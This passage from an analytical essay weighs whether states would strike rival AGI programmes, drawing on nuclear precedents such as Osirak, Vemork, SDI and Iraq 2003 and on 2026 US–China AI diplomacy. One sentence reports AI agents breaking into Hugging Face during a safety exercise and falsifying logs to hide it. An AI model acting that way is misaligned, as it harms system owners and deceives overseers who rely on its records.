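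Fuhrmann's survey lists seven pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other's programme before the other had nuclear weapons, but held back. For example, India and Pakistan each considered attacking the other, the United States considered attacking China, and the Soviet Union considered attacking South Africa. Six of the eight attacking pairs in the table above had acted by the time he wrote, so governments that seriously consider an attack seem to go through with it nearly half the time. Counting only peacetime cases, two led to an attack and seven did not.

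Even the lower proportion is probably too high, because the missing cases are mostly ones in which leaders considered a strike and rejected it. The bombing of a reactor is hard to hide, but the only record of a cabinet discussion may be a file that nobody has opened, and the archives of several likely attackers remain closed.

### Whether fear of retaliation holds attackers back

The study's most surprising result is that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. Concern about international condemnation did not appear to affect their willingness to strike either. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that governments will accept serious consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would gravely threaten them. If this held for AI, the argument's fourth premise, that the attacker expects to be able to bear the retaliation, would be much easier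 to satisfy.

But every target in the study lacked nuclear weapons, so the attackers risked only conventional retaliation. Some targets were already at war with their attackers and fighting back as hard as they could. The result is not direct evidence about attacking a country that can destroy the attacker's cities.

Even among non-nuclear targets, a deterrent effect could easily fail to show up in the statistics. A neighbour with a strong army is more dangerous to attack but also more frightening as a future nuclear power, and these effects may cancel out. Counting attacks together with serious consideration makes deterrence even harder to detect, because a government that plans an attack and then abandons it for fear of retaliation still counts as a positive case. With few attacks in the data, a statistically insignificant result may only mean that the effect is hard to measure.

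Some attacks look so hopeless that governments never consider them. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed the facilities on its own. If researchers study only the governments that considered an attack, they leave out such cases and leaders seem bolder than they are. Studying all pairs of hostile states keeps these cases in the data, as years in which no attack was made or considered. Researchers should then be able to detect deterrence, provided they measure the capacity to retaliate well. A general index of national power may be a poor measure because it could understate the threat from a country like North Korea, which is poor but has artillery that can reach Seoul.

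An attack may have been feasible even when there is no record that a state considered one. Whitlark's work suggests that some leaders may believe they can live with the rival's bomb.

The expected consequences of an attack appear more important in the case histories than in the statistics. Fuhrmann says the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. He adds that India spared Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, and that President George W. Bush declined Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected a severe political reaction. Fuhrmann acknowledges that many such factors were insignificant in the statistical analysis. *Replication Data for: Unfair fights*, which accompanies another study, reports that preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts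 out much stronger. Attackers who pick much weaker opponents presumably give some thought to how those opponents could retaliate.

The record contains few cases involving states that already had nuclear weapons. American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, Soviet leaders contemplated striking China in 1969, and Libya looked for partners to attack Israel's Dimona reactor after the Osirak raid, but none of them attacked. The exception is Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. This is a weak precedent for a peacetime strike because the United States and its allies were already bombing Iraq heavily.

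The claim that the threat of retaliation does not deter attacks is therefore defensible only in a narrow form: a non-nuclear state's ability to fight back has not reliably protected its nuclear programme, particularly in wartime.

### Two ways to calculate a base rate

The base rate, or how often an event occurred in comparable past cases, depends heavily here on which cases one counts. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled them. Roughly ten more made a serious attempt: Germany, Iraq, Iran, Syria, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan, Yugoslavia, Argentina and Brazil. Historians dispute some of these, but 20 programmes is a reasonable round number. Other states attacked four of the 20, or one in five: Germany's, Iraq's, Iran's and Syria's. Three of those four, or 15 percent of all programmes, suffered a peacetime strike.

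Calculating a rate per hostile pair per year requires deciding which states counted as likely attackers. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in the appendix to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, identify the countries that each would-be nuclear power saw as direct and independent threats. As an illustration, suppose that each of the 20 programmes had two such adversaries and lasted 15 years, which makes 20 × 2 × 15 = 600 pair-years. The table of attacks shows eight attacks if only the first within each pair is counted, three of them in peacetime.

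| Base rate | All attacks | Peacetime attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Per programme | 4 of 20, or 20% | 3 of 20, or 15% |
| Per hostile pair per year | 8 of 600, or 1.3% | 3 of 600, or 0.5% |

The same record can thus make peacetime attacks look fairly common, at about one programme in seven, or very rare, at one chance in 200 per adversary each year. These figures are consistent because a risk of 0.5 percent a year adds up to about 7 percent over 15 years, and a second adversary roughly doubles it. Counting every country in the world as a possible attacker, perhaps 150 on average over the period, would lower the peacetime rate to about one in 15,000 per pair per year. That rate would be almost useless, because it would mostly reflect countries, such as Zambia, that seldom attack anyone.

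Which of the two rates better fits AI depends on how the risk of a strike builds up. Suppose the critical stage of an AI race lasts two years. If the risk accumulates with time, the chance of a strike within a hostile pair would be about 1 percent. If each programme instead passes through one dangerous period, however long or short, the better figure is the share of hostile pairs that ended in a peacetime strike, which is three out of 40, or 7.5 percent. The theory of preventive war supports the second reading, because a faster shift in power gives the declining state more reason to attack, but the nuclear record can't show which reading is right.

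Both figures are fragile. Three peacetime strikes are consistent with a true annual rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5 percent, and that range does not include uncertainty about the assumed 600 pair-years. Israel carried out all three strikes, and none was against a nuclear-armed state. An estimate for the United States and China has to exclude both Israeli attacks and targets without nuclear weapons, and either exclusion reduces the peacetime count to zero.

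### Wars to forestall an imminent attack

Truly pre-emptive wars are rarer still. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (Dan Reiter, 1995) found three among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

Adding preventive wars makes the total much larger. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that the two kinds together made up 19 to 33 percent of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic era, with a best estimate of 29 percent, or about 23 wars. If Reiter's three are the only pre-emptive ones, roughly 20 were preventive, though the two lists do not cover exactly the same wars. Fear of a distant threat therefore seems to have started far more wars than fear of an imminent attack.

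Part of the reason is political. RAND cites Israel's decision not to strike Egypt first in October 1973, when the political drawbacks outweighed a considerable military advantage. A government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose the allies it needs for the war that follows. In an AI crisis, this risk might restrain a state that expected its rival to attack within days, but it would do less to restrain one that feared permanent inferiority, because that state would lose its chance to act if it waited.

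## How states act on threats that do not yet exist

When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, governments knew what an atomic bomb could do and that a determined state could build one. A government worried about a rival's superintelligence, by contrast, faces a *speculative threat*, meaning a capability whose feasibility, date and effect are all in doubt. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AGI in similar terms, but adds that governments should still take precautions despite the uncertainty.

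Several small doubts can together make a threat too unlikely to justify an attack. Suppose a leader thinks it 80 percent likely that a rival's system is feasible, 80 percent likely that a feasible system will arrive soon enough to matter, and 80 percent likely that one arriving in time will overturn the balance of power. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, which is below the 60 percent at which the declining state attacked in the earlier example. If the leader expects national ruin, worth −1 in that example, the threshold drops to 20 percent, and the leader need only think each step 59 percent likely to pass it. Whether a speculative threat can justify an attack therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome looks, which is also the hardest thing to estimate.

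Governments have faced such doubts before. The German atomic bomb and the American missile shield of the 1980s fully fit the definition. Iraq in 2003 fits it only partly, because the weapons it was suspected of having were certainly feasible and the doubt was whether Iraq had them.

### Heavy water and the German bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found the first evidence that uranium atoms can split. Few physicists thought a bomb practical until March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of the isotope uranium-235 might be enough. They told the British government that they knew of no one else who had had the idea, but that Germany might already be building a bomb because all the relevant theory was in print.

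Most of the other evidence was just as indirect. Germany had excellent physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia. It also wanted heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and make plutonium, another material for bombs. The only plant producing heavy water in quantity was at Vemork in Norway. Germany occupied Norway in 1940 and ordered the plant to produce more, which gave the Allies a target.

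The first attempt to sabotage the heavy-water plant at Vemork, Norway, in November 1942, ended when two gliders carrying British engineers crashed and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the plant at night and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water. Nobody was hurt, and the plant was working again within months. American bombers raided Vemork in November 1943, killing about twenty civilians but doing little harm to the heavy-water cells in the basement. Germany nevertheless gave up production there and tried to ship the remaining stock home. Saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it in February 1944, killing eighteen people.

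Germany never came close to building a bomb. By early 1942, army officials had decided that the country's uranium project could not produce a weapon in time for the war, and they cut their support. The scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. British analysts concluded in early 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb, but the Americans were less sure until they captured German papers in Strasbourg that November. The raids did some damage to the project. Kurt Diebner, one of its leaders, later blamed the loss of Norwegian heavy water for the failure to get a reactor running. Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been years away from a weapon.

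The case is good evidence for the first premise, that governments can come to fear a weapon nobody has built. The Allies did so on the word of a few scientists. It also supports the second premise, since they did not wait for proof. But because it happened in wartime, it is weak evidence of what they would have done in peacetime. In March 1940, while Norway was still neutral, a French agent persuaded the same plant's owners to hand over their entire stock of heavy water. The Allies' main response to the prospect of a German bomb was to build their own, which cost far more than the Norwegian operations.

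### Star Wars and the Soviet deterrent

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a plan for a missile shield, soon named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and nicknamed Star Wars. According to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him, and later writing on SDI relied almost entirely on American sources. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2013) helped to correct this imbalance by publishing and analysing Soviet documents.

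Even an imperfect shield could alarm Moscow, because it would be most useful to the side that struck first. Suppose the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads and an American first strike destroyed nine tenths of them. A shield that stopped nine tenths of the remaining 1,000 would let through 100. Without the first strike, the same shield would let through 1,000. Within days of the speech, Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, said the Americans were trying to disarm his country. In terms of the MAIM argument, the United States had announced on television that it meant to escape nuclear deterrence.

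Podvig finds that the Soviets never had a uniform view of SDI, and that policy emerged from complicated interactions among the military, the defence industry and political leaders. Soviet scientists, led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, argued that missile designers could defeat a space-based shield for a small fraction of its cost, for example with decoys, extra warheads or rockets that burned out before a laser could hit them.

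In the mid-1980s the Soviet government began several projects for new intercontinental missiles that could get through an SDI-like system (Podvig 2013). Americans have claimed that SDI taught Moscow the futility of investing in missiles, but Podvig's evidence suggests it had the opposite effect. Mikhail Gorbachev also tried to stop the programme by negotiation. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he asked Reagan to confine SDI research to the laboratory, but Reagan refused and the summit ended without an agreement. A few months later Gorbachev dropped the condition, and in December 1987 the two men signed a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles but did not limit SDI. The programme never produced a workable defence. In the later journal version of his study, Podvig accepts that Soviet concern was serious but concludes that SDI was not decisive in moving arms control forward.

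Moscow's reasons for not attacking must be inferred, but the likely ones are fairly clear. The programme consisted of research at many sites in a country that could destroy the Soviet Union. Waiting was also fairly safe, because the shield would have taken years to deploy in full view, and satellites are easier to shoot down than missiles. The Soviet Union could have responded later if less drastic measures had failed.

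People who expect attacks on AI programmes can fairly object to the comparison with the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). If an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, takes only months, a rival that waits for deployment may have no later chance to act. SDI also failed, so nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if the tests had gone well and the United States had begun deploying interceptors. The episode does show that a nuclear-armed government can believe a rival is trying to neutralise its deterrent and still respond with missiles and diplomacy instead of an attack.

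### Iraq and the weapons that were gone

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but experts at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement as a whole. A report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger drew on documents that turned out to be forged. An Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, had invented his account of mobile biological laboratories.

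Analysts had some reason to think the worst, because after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors had found an Iraqi nuclear programme far larger than Western intelligence had known about, and nobody wanted to miss another. But inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and by early 2003 had found no stockpiles. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that his staff had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its hidden chemical stockpile in 1991.

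The group also found that Saddam Hussein had kept some ambiguity about his weapons, largely to deter Iran. Debs and Monteiro describe a problem in which an accused state cannot clear itself, and Iraq was an extreme case because it was partly sustaining the suspicion itself.

The evidence on Iraq's weapons programmes had changed little since the 1990s, when Washington relied on sanctions and occasional air strikes, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed how American officials read it. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told the Senate in July 2003 that the United States had acted because it saw old evidence in a new light, not because it had made a dramatic new discovery. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, also describes American policy moving towards prevention after the attacks, with a new national security strategy centred on "rogue" regimes. Gavin, a historian, thinks the fears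 behind this shift were alarmist at best, because one or two crude bombs could never compare with the threat of full nuclear exchange that earlier governments had learned to live with.

Historians still argue over how much the weapons motivated the invasion and how much they served to justify it. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some members of the administration hoped to remake the politics of the region. Even so, the administration could use the danger to win support for an invasion because enough people believed the danger was real. President George W. Bush argued that final proof might come as a mushroom cloud. This argument treats the second premise as a reason to act before the first is established, and it would apply equally to superintelligence.

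### What moved governments to act

| | German bomb | SDI | Iraq 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the programme | Indirect | Public announcement | Indirect and partly false |
| Object to point at | The Vemork plant | Research at many sites | Tubes and suspected laboratories |
| Recent shock | German conquests of 1940 | None comparable | 11 September 2001 |
| Expected cost of attacking | Low, in a war already under way | Nuclear retaliation | Low |
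| Main response | A rival bomb project, with raids | New missiles and talks | Invasion |

States have not responded more severely when their evidence was better. Moscow knew that the Strategic Defense Initiative existed, because Reagan had announced it and Congress was funding it, but did not attack. Washington invaded Iraq over a programme that it had inferred from aluminium tubes and informants. This suggests that better intelligence about a rival's AI would not by itself make an attack likely, and that poor intelligence would not reliably prevent one.

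A concrete object seems to matter more, if only because leaders have to persuade others. It gives a government something to show and a target to strike, whether or not the government understands what the object is for. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, showed the Security Council drawings of mobile laboratories that did not exist. Destroying the plant at Vemork did hurt the German project, though the Allies were wrong about how far that project had got.

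Hostility may be necessary for an attack, but it was strong in all three cases, so it can't explain why the Soviet Union held back. The three cases also can't show whether a recent shock or low expected losses mattered more, because both were present when states attacked and both were missing for SDI. If only one factor explained the difference, expected losses would be the best candidate, because the Soviet Union would have expected heavy losses from attacking American laboratories even after a recent shock. A shock probably matters most when a state already expects tolerable losses from an attack, as Washington did in 2003.

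### What Washington and Beijing say and do

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House has said that Xi Jinping agreed to use the term too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An American official who speaks of super intelligence may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot, so the phrase is not evidence that the government expects systems far beyond human ability.

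President Trump's remarks about the technology are mostly enthusiastic. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called it "almost completely good" but said it needs watching. He also rejected any global regulation that might stifle it. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more concerned about China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that some Chinese models are dangerous because people are using them in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead. He added that China is probably many years behind in chips. Bessent was describing a present nuisance from a competitor he believes the United States is beating, which falls far short of the fear that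 the first premise requires.

American policy has been tougher than this language suggests. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting such chips remotely. Such controls slow a rival's AI programme without force. A government would adopt them if it feared Chinese AGI, but also if it only wanted to protect a commercial and military lead.

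Some American officials have considered the more drastic possibility. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the people behind the 2022 export controls included Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, and that senior Biden officials grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out the following month. Because the worry spread after the controls were introduced, it cannot fully explain them. Still, concern about a speculative AI threat can reach the White House, and officials who held it turned to export rules.

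Xi's public statements about AI stress usefulness and control. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, and its central message included an "application-oriented approach", according to AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. In Shenzhen, Xi called on China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new chip rule. None of these statements describes American AGI as a threat to China's survival. This is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders privately believe, because a government planning sabotage would have good reason to keep quiet.

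### What analysts infer about China's aims

Outside the two governments, analysts disagree about whether China is trying to build AGI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to build AGI. The Wire China likewise sees no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. But the Jamestown Foundation (2025) calls AGI a critical objective of state technology planning, noting that a 2017 government plan already listed general AI models and theory among its aims.

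Part of the disagreement is about what counts as pursuing AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents state support for AI in robots and drones. China backs this work both for commercial reasons and as a different route to AGI from the large models favoured in the United States. Observers who look only for giant data centres would miss it, but if they count every robotics grant, they could mistake ordinary commercial research for an AGI project.

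CNAS considers four interpretations of how far China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that the truth is a messy, changing mixture of all four. It thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. This is a sensible judgement given the mixed evidence, but it is of little help to forecasters.

These analysts all ask whether China wants AGI, but an attack would depend on whether China fears America's. A government that puts applications first might be badly frightened by an American breakthrough because it had nothing similar. But if it puts applications first because it thinks AGI is a fantasy, it might see an American project as a waste of money.

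### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The two governments have begun to discuss some of these dangers. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders also agreed on a separate channel for defusing serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the terms, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

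Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

It is still unclear what the channel would be used for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. This has already happened between private companies. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report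 such events, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans must be involved in any major military action in which AI plays a part. No written statement from the talks includes this. China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article notes that Xi and President Joe Biden reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain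 chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

A working channel could still keep a government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It would do little about the fear behind MAIM, because it deals with accidents and sets no limit on what either country may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

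AGI in late 2026 meets some of the conditions that preceded the earlier attacks, but not others. The rivalry is real, although the two presidents embraced in public in November. Data centres are easy to identify, but most serve ordinary customers. The Hugging Face break-in was something of a shock, but it came from an American company's experiment, so neither government had an enemy to blame. Two months later, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline.

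### Whether security services will see it in time

Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence agencies to understand the stakes well before a crisis. They say many American national security analysts already know the argument about superintelligence, and Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. They also expect ideas about acceptable conduct to change quickly once the danger is clear, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney partly agrees, and sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence.

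Delaney also gives good reasons for doubt. Influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could watch American work closely and still misjudge it. Spying can reveal what a laboratory has built, but predicting the effects of a new technology is much harder. Delaney thinks the Chinese establishment may also struggle to take talk of a decisive strategic advantage seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that Chinese analysts must be as alert as American ones doesn't answer this, because leaders would still have to believe the analysts' warnings before acting on them.

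The earlier cases suggest that leaders depend heavily on the scientists who reach them. Refugee physicists raised the alarm about a German bomb, while Velikhov and his colleagues gave Soviet leaders reasons to think SDI could be beaten. With AI, many of the best-informed scientists work for the companies building it, and officials may suspect them of exaggerating its power to raise money or win government support. Some still warn of danger. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a vastly superior superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a ban on building one. She wanted Congress to restrain American laboratories, so even an official who accepts the warning may not see a foreign programme as the thing to stop.

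Governments have also been slow to act on such warnings. Albert Einstein's letter about a possible German bomb reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, but the United States did not commit to a full-scale project until about two years later. A similar delay would still leave time for an attack if a recursion took several years, but not if it took six months. Leaders would not be starting from nothing, because warnings about superintelligence have been public for years and intelligence agencies already watch their rivals' laboratories. But it could still take time to persuade a president or party leader that the latest warning differs from earlier ones.

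## Osirak, Syria and other strikes on weaker states

The third premise is that an attack sets the programme back. Without that delay, a government gains little by attacking, even if it recognises the threat in time. Photographs of a wrecked building are a poor measure of the delay, because they don't show how much the programme depended on the building or how hard the state will work to replace it.

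A strike that destroys its target can still fail if it makes the state work faster afterwards. Suppose a programme has ten years of work left and a strike destroys two years' worth. At the old pace, the state would finish two years late. But if the strike frightens its leaders into speeding up the work by 50%, the twelve years of work take eight, and the state gets the weapon two years earlier than it would have without the strike. The two effects cancel out when the pace rises by 20%, which is the work destroyed (two years) divided by the work that was left before the strike (ten years). If the programme was making no progress, a strike could not delay it, so a strike that prompts the state to speed it up can only help it.

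Nobody can observe when a bombed programme would otherwise have finished. People who agree on all the facts of a raid can therefore disagree about whether it worked, as they have about Osirak for more than forty years.

### The reactor Israel feared

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused and instead sold it a 70-megawatt research reactor, Osirak. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter (2005) argues that Israel's raid on the reactor did not much delay an Iraqi bomb, but accepts that Iraq wanted one. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

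Israel had reason to believe him. Iraq had fought it in 1948 and 1973, and Israel had hidden its own weapons programme behind the Dimona reactor, so its leaders knew how a state could use a civilian project as cover. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by the former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, says that Israel first asked France to cancel the sale, then leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979 saboteurs set off explosions at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Assassins killed three scientists working on the project. Ramberg attributes the sabotage and the killings to Israel, and none of it stopped the reactor. Israel thus tried persuasion and sabotage before bombing, which is roughly how Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to escalate against a rival's AI programme.

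Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed the raid to his security cabinet in October 1980. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and expected serious political damage from an attack. Begin said he would not allow another Holocaust, and he prevailed. He also wanted to bomb the reactor before it started up, to avoid spreading radioactive material. This gave Israel a deadline that had little to do with how close Iraq was to a weapon.

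### How suitable the reactor was

Even the most sophisticated plutonium bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and a first attempt would probably need more. To make plutonium at Osirak, Iraq would have had to place extra uranium in or around the core, where neutrons would convert some of it. Reiter collects several estimates of how much plutonium this could have produced.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
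|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

Some of the differences may come from assumptions about how boldly Iraq would cheat. The CIA thought a blanket of uranium around the core could raise output to 10 kilograms a year, but that Iraq would have trouble hiding it from inspectors or the French. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection. The reactor also had faulty pipes, which Mahdi Obeidi, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, said would have cost about $25 million to repair.

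Cheating would have been hard. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and international inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used up extra fuel, and France could have cut off the supply when it noticed. By December 1981 France had decided to supply any rebuilt reactor only with a new fuel called Caramel, which was enriched to 7 percent instead of 93 and could not be used directly in a bomb.

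These safeguards had weaknesses. Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months after an Iranian raid in 1980, saying the plant was unsafe, although French staff stayed and inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. The agreement guaranteed a French presence only until 1989. France decided about Caramel after the Israeli raid, which may have influenced the decision. Reiter thinks President François Mitterrand, who took office shortly before the raid, might have insisted on Caramel anyway. The safeguards would probably have worked for most of the 1980s, but they offered less assurance after that.

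According to Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for International Security, Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience that it would need if it later acquired a better reactor without inspectors. Begin could therefore have been right about Saddam's ambitions even if he was wrong about what this reactor would produce.

### The raid and the responses

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in under two minutes. They killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and all the aircraft returned. The bombs also wrecked an underground hall where Iraq might have made smaller amounts of plutonium. But Iraq still had about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that France had delivered as fuel in 1980. Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, it tried and failed to make a bomb from this fuel.

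The UN Security Council condemned the attack and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted for the resolution and suspended delivery of four F-16s to Israel for two months, according to the online encyclopaedia entry *Operation Opera*. Opinion became more favourable after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his country's job easier. FlaglerLive quotes Bill Clinton calling the raid "a really good thing" in retrospect.

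Iraq did not retaliate against Israel at the time, but it expanded its nuclear programme and hid it better. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to spread out their facilities, disguise sources of heat and build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the structure standing. On Jafar's advice, Iraq also stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. This meant inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere.

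### Whether the raid stopped an Iraqi bomb

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the Osirak raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, published by the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, puts the delay at decades and notes that Iraq never got the bomb. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the raid delayed Saddam just long enough to leave him without a bomb in 1991, when defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended his chances.

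Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on several new Iraqi sources and reached a different conclusion. She had interviewed Jafar and other scientists after the American invasion of 2003. She found that before the raid, Iraq's pursuit of the bomb was "both directionless and disorganized". It lacked larger facilities free from inspection, basic organisational resources and consistent direction from its leaders. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

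Some Iraqi scientists go further. Imad Khadduri, who worked on the earlier programme, says in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program* that he had been certain it would not have a military use. Arms Control Wonk (2005) describes Iraqi scientists as unanimous that Osirak was not part of a secret weapons programme. But Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist, wrote that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979. Several people familiar with the programme consider Hamza unreliable, but scientists under suspicion have reason to present their early work as peaceful. Braut-Hegghammer's argument is stronger than Khadduri's because it requires only that Iraq was disorganised, which could be true even if Saddam wanted a bomb.

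Jeremy Tamsett gives the most detailed defence of the raid. He argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which caused supply and engineering problems that it had not overcome by 1991. Without the raid, Iraq might have spent its enrichment money on secret plutonium reactors instead. Iraq did begin planning one in 1985, but only after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, and the plan never got beyond theoretical studies. Reiter adds that Tamsett's estimate of Osirak's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is about three times the Israeli estimate.

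Reiter also points out that by 1991 Iraq had not solved several problems it would have faced with either material. It still had to perfect the explosive lenses that compress the core, build a device to start the chain reaction, and make a weapon small enough for an aircraft or missile to carry. If 7,000 people had not managed this by 1991, a smaller and less organised programme probably would not have either. This counts heavily against the claim that the raid saved the American-led coalition from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq.

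Supporters of the raid can still argue that Saddam would have expanded the programme anyway, because he was at war with Iran and wanted a bomb. If so, the raid deserves less blame for the expansion and more credit for forcing Iraq onto a harder route. In Jafar's account, Saddam linked the new effort directly to the Israeli attack, which suggests that the raid did prompt the expansion. But leaders sometimes cite a recent event to justify something they already wanted to do.

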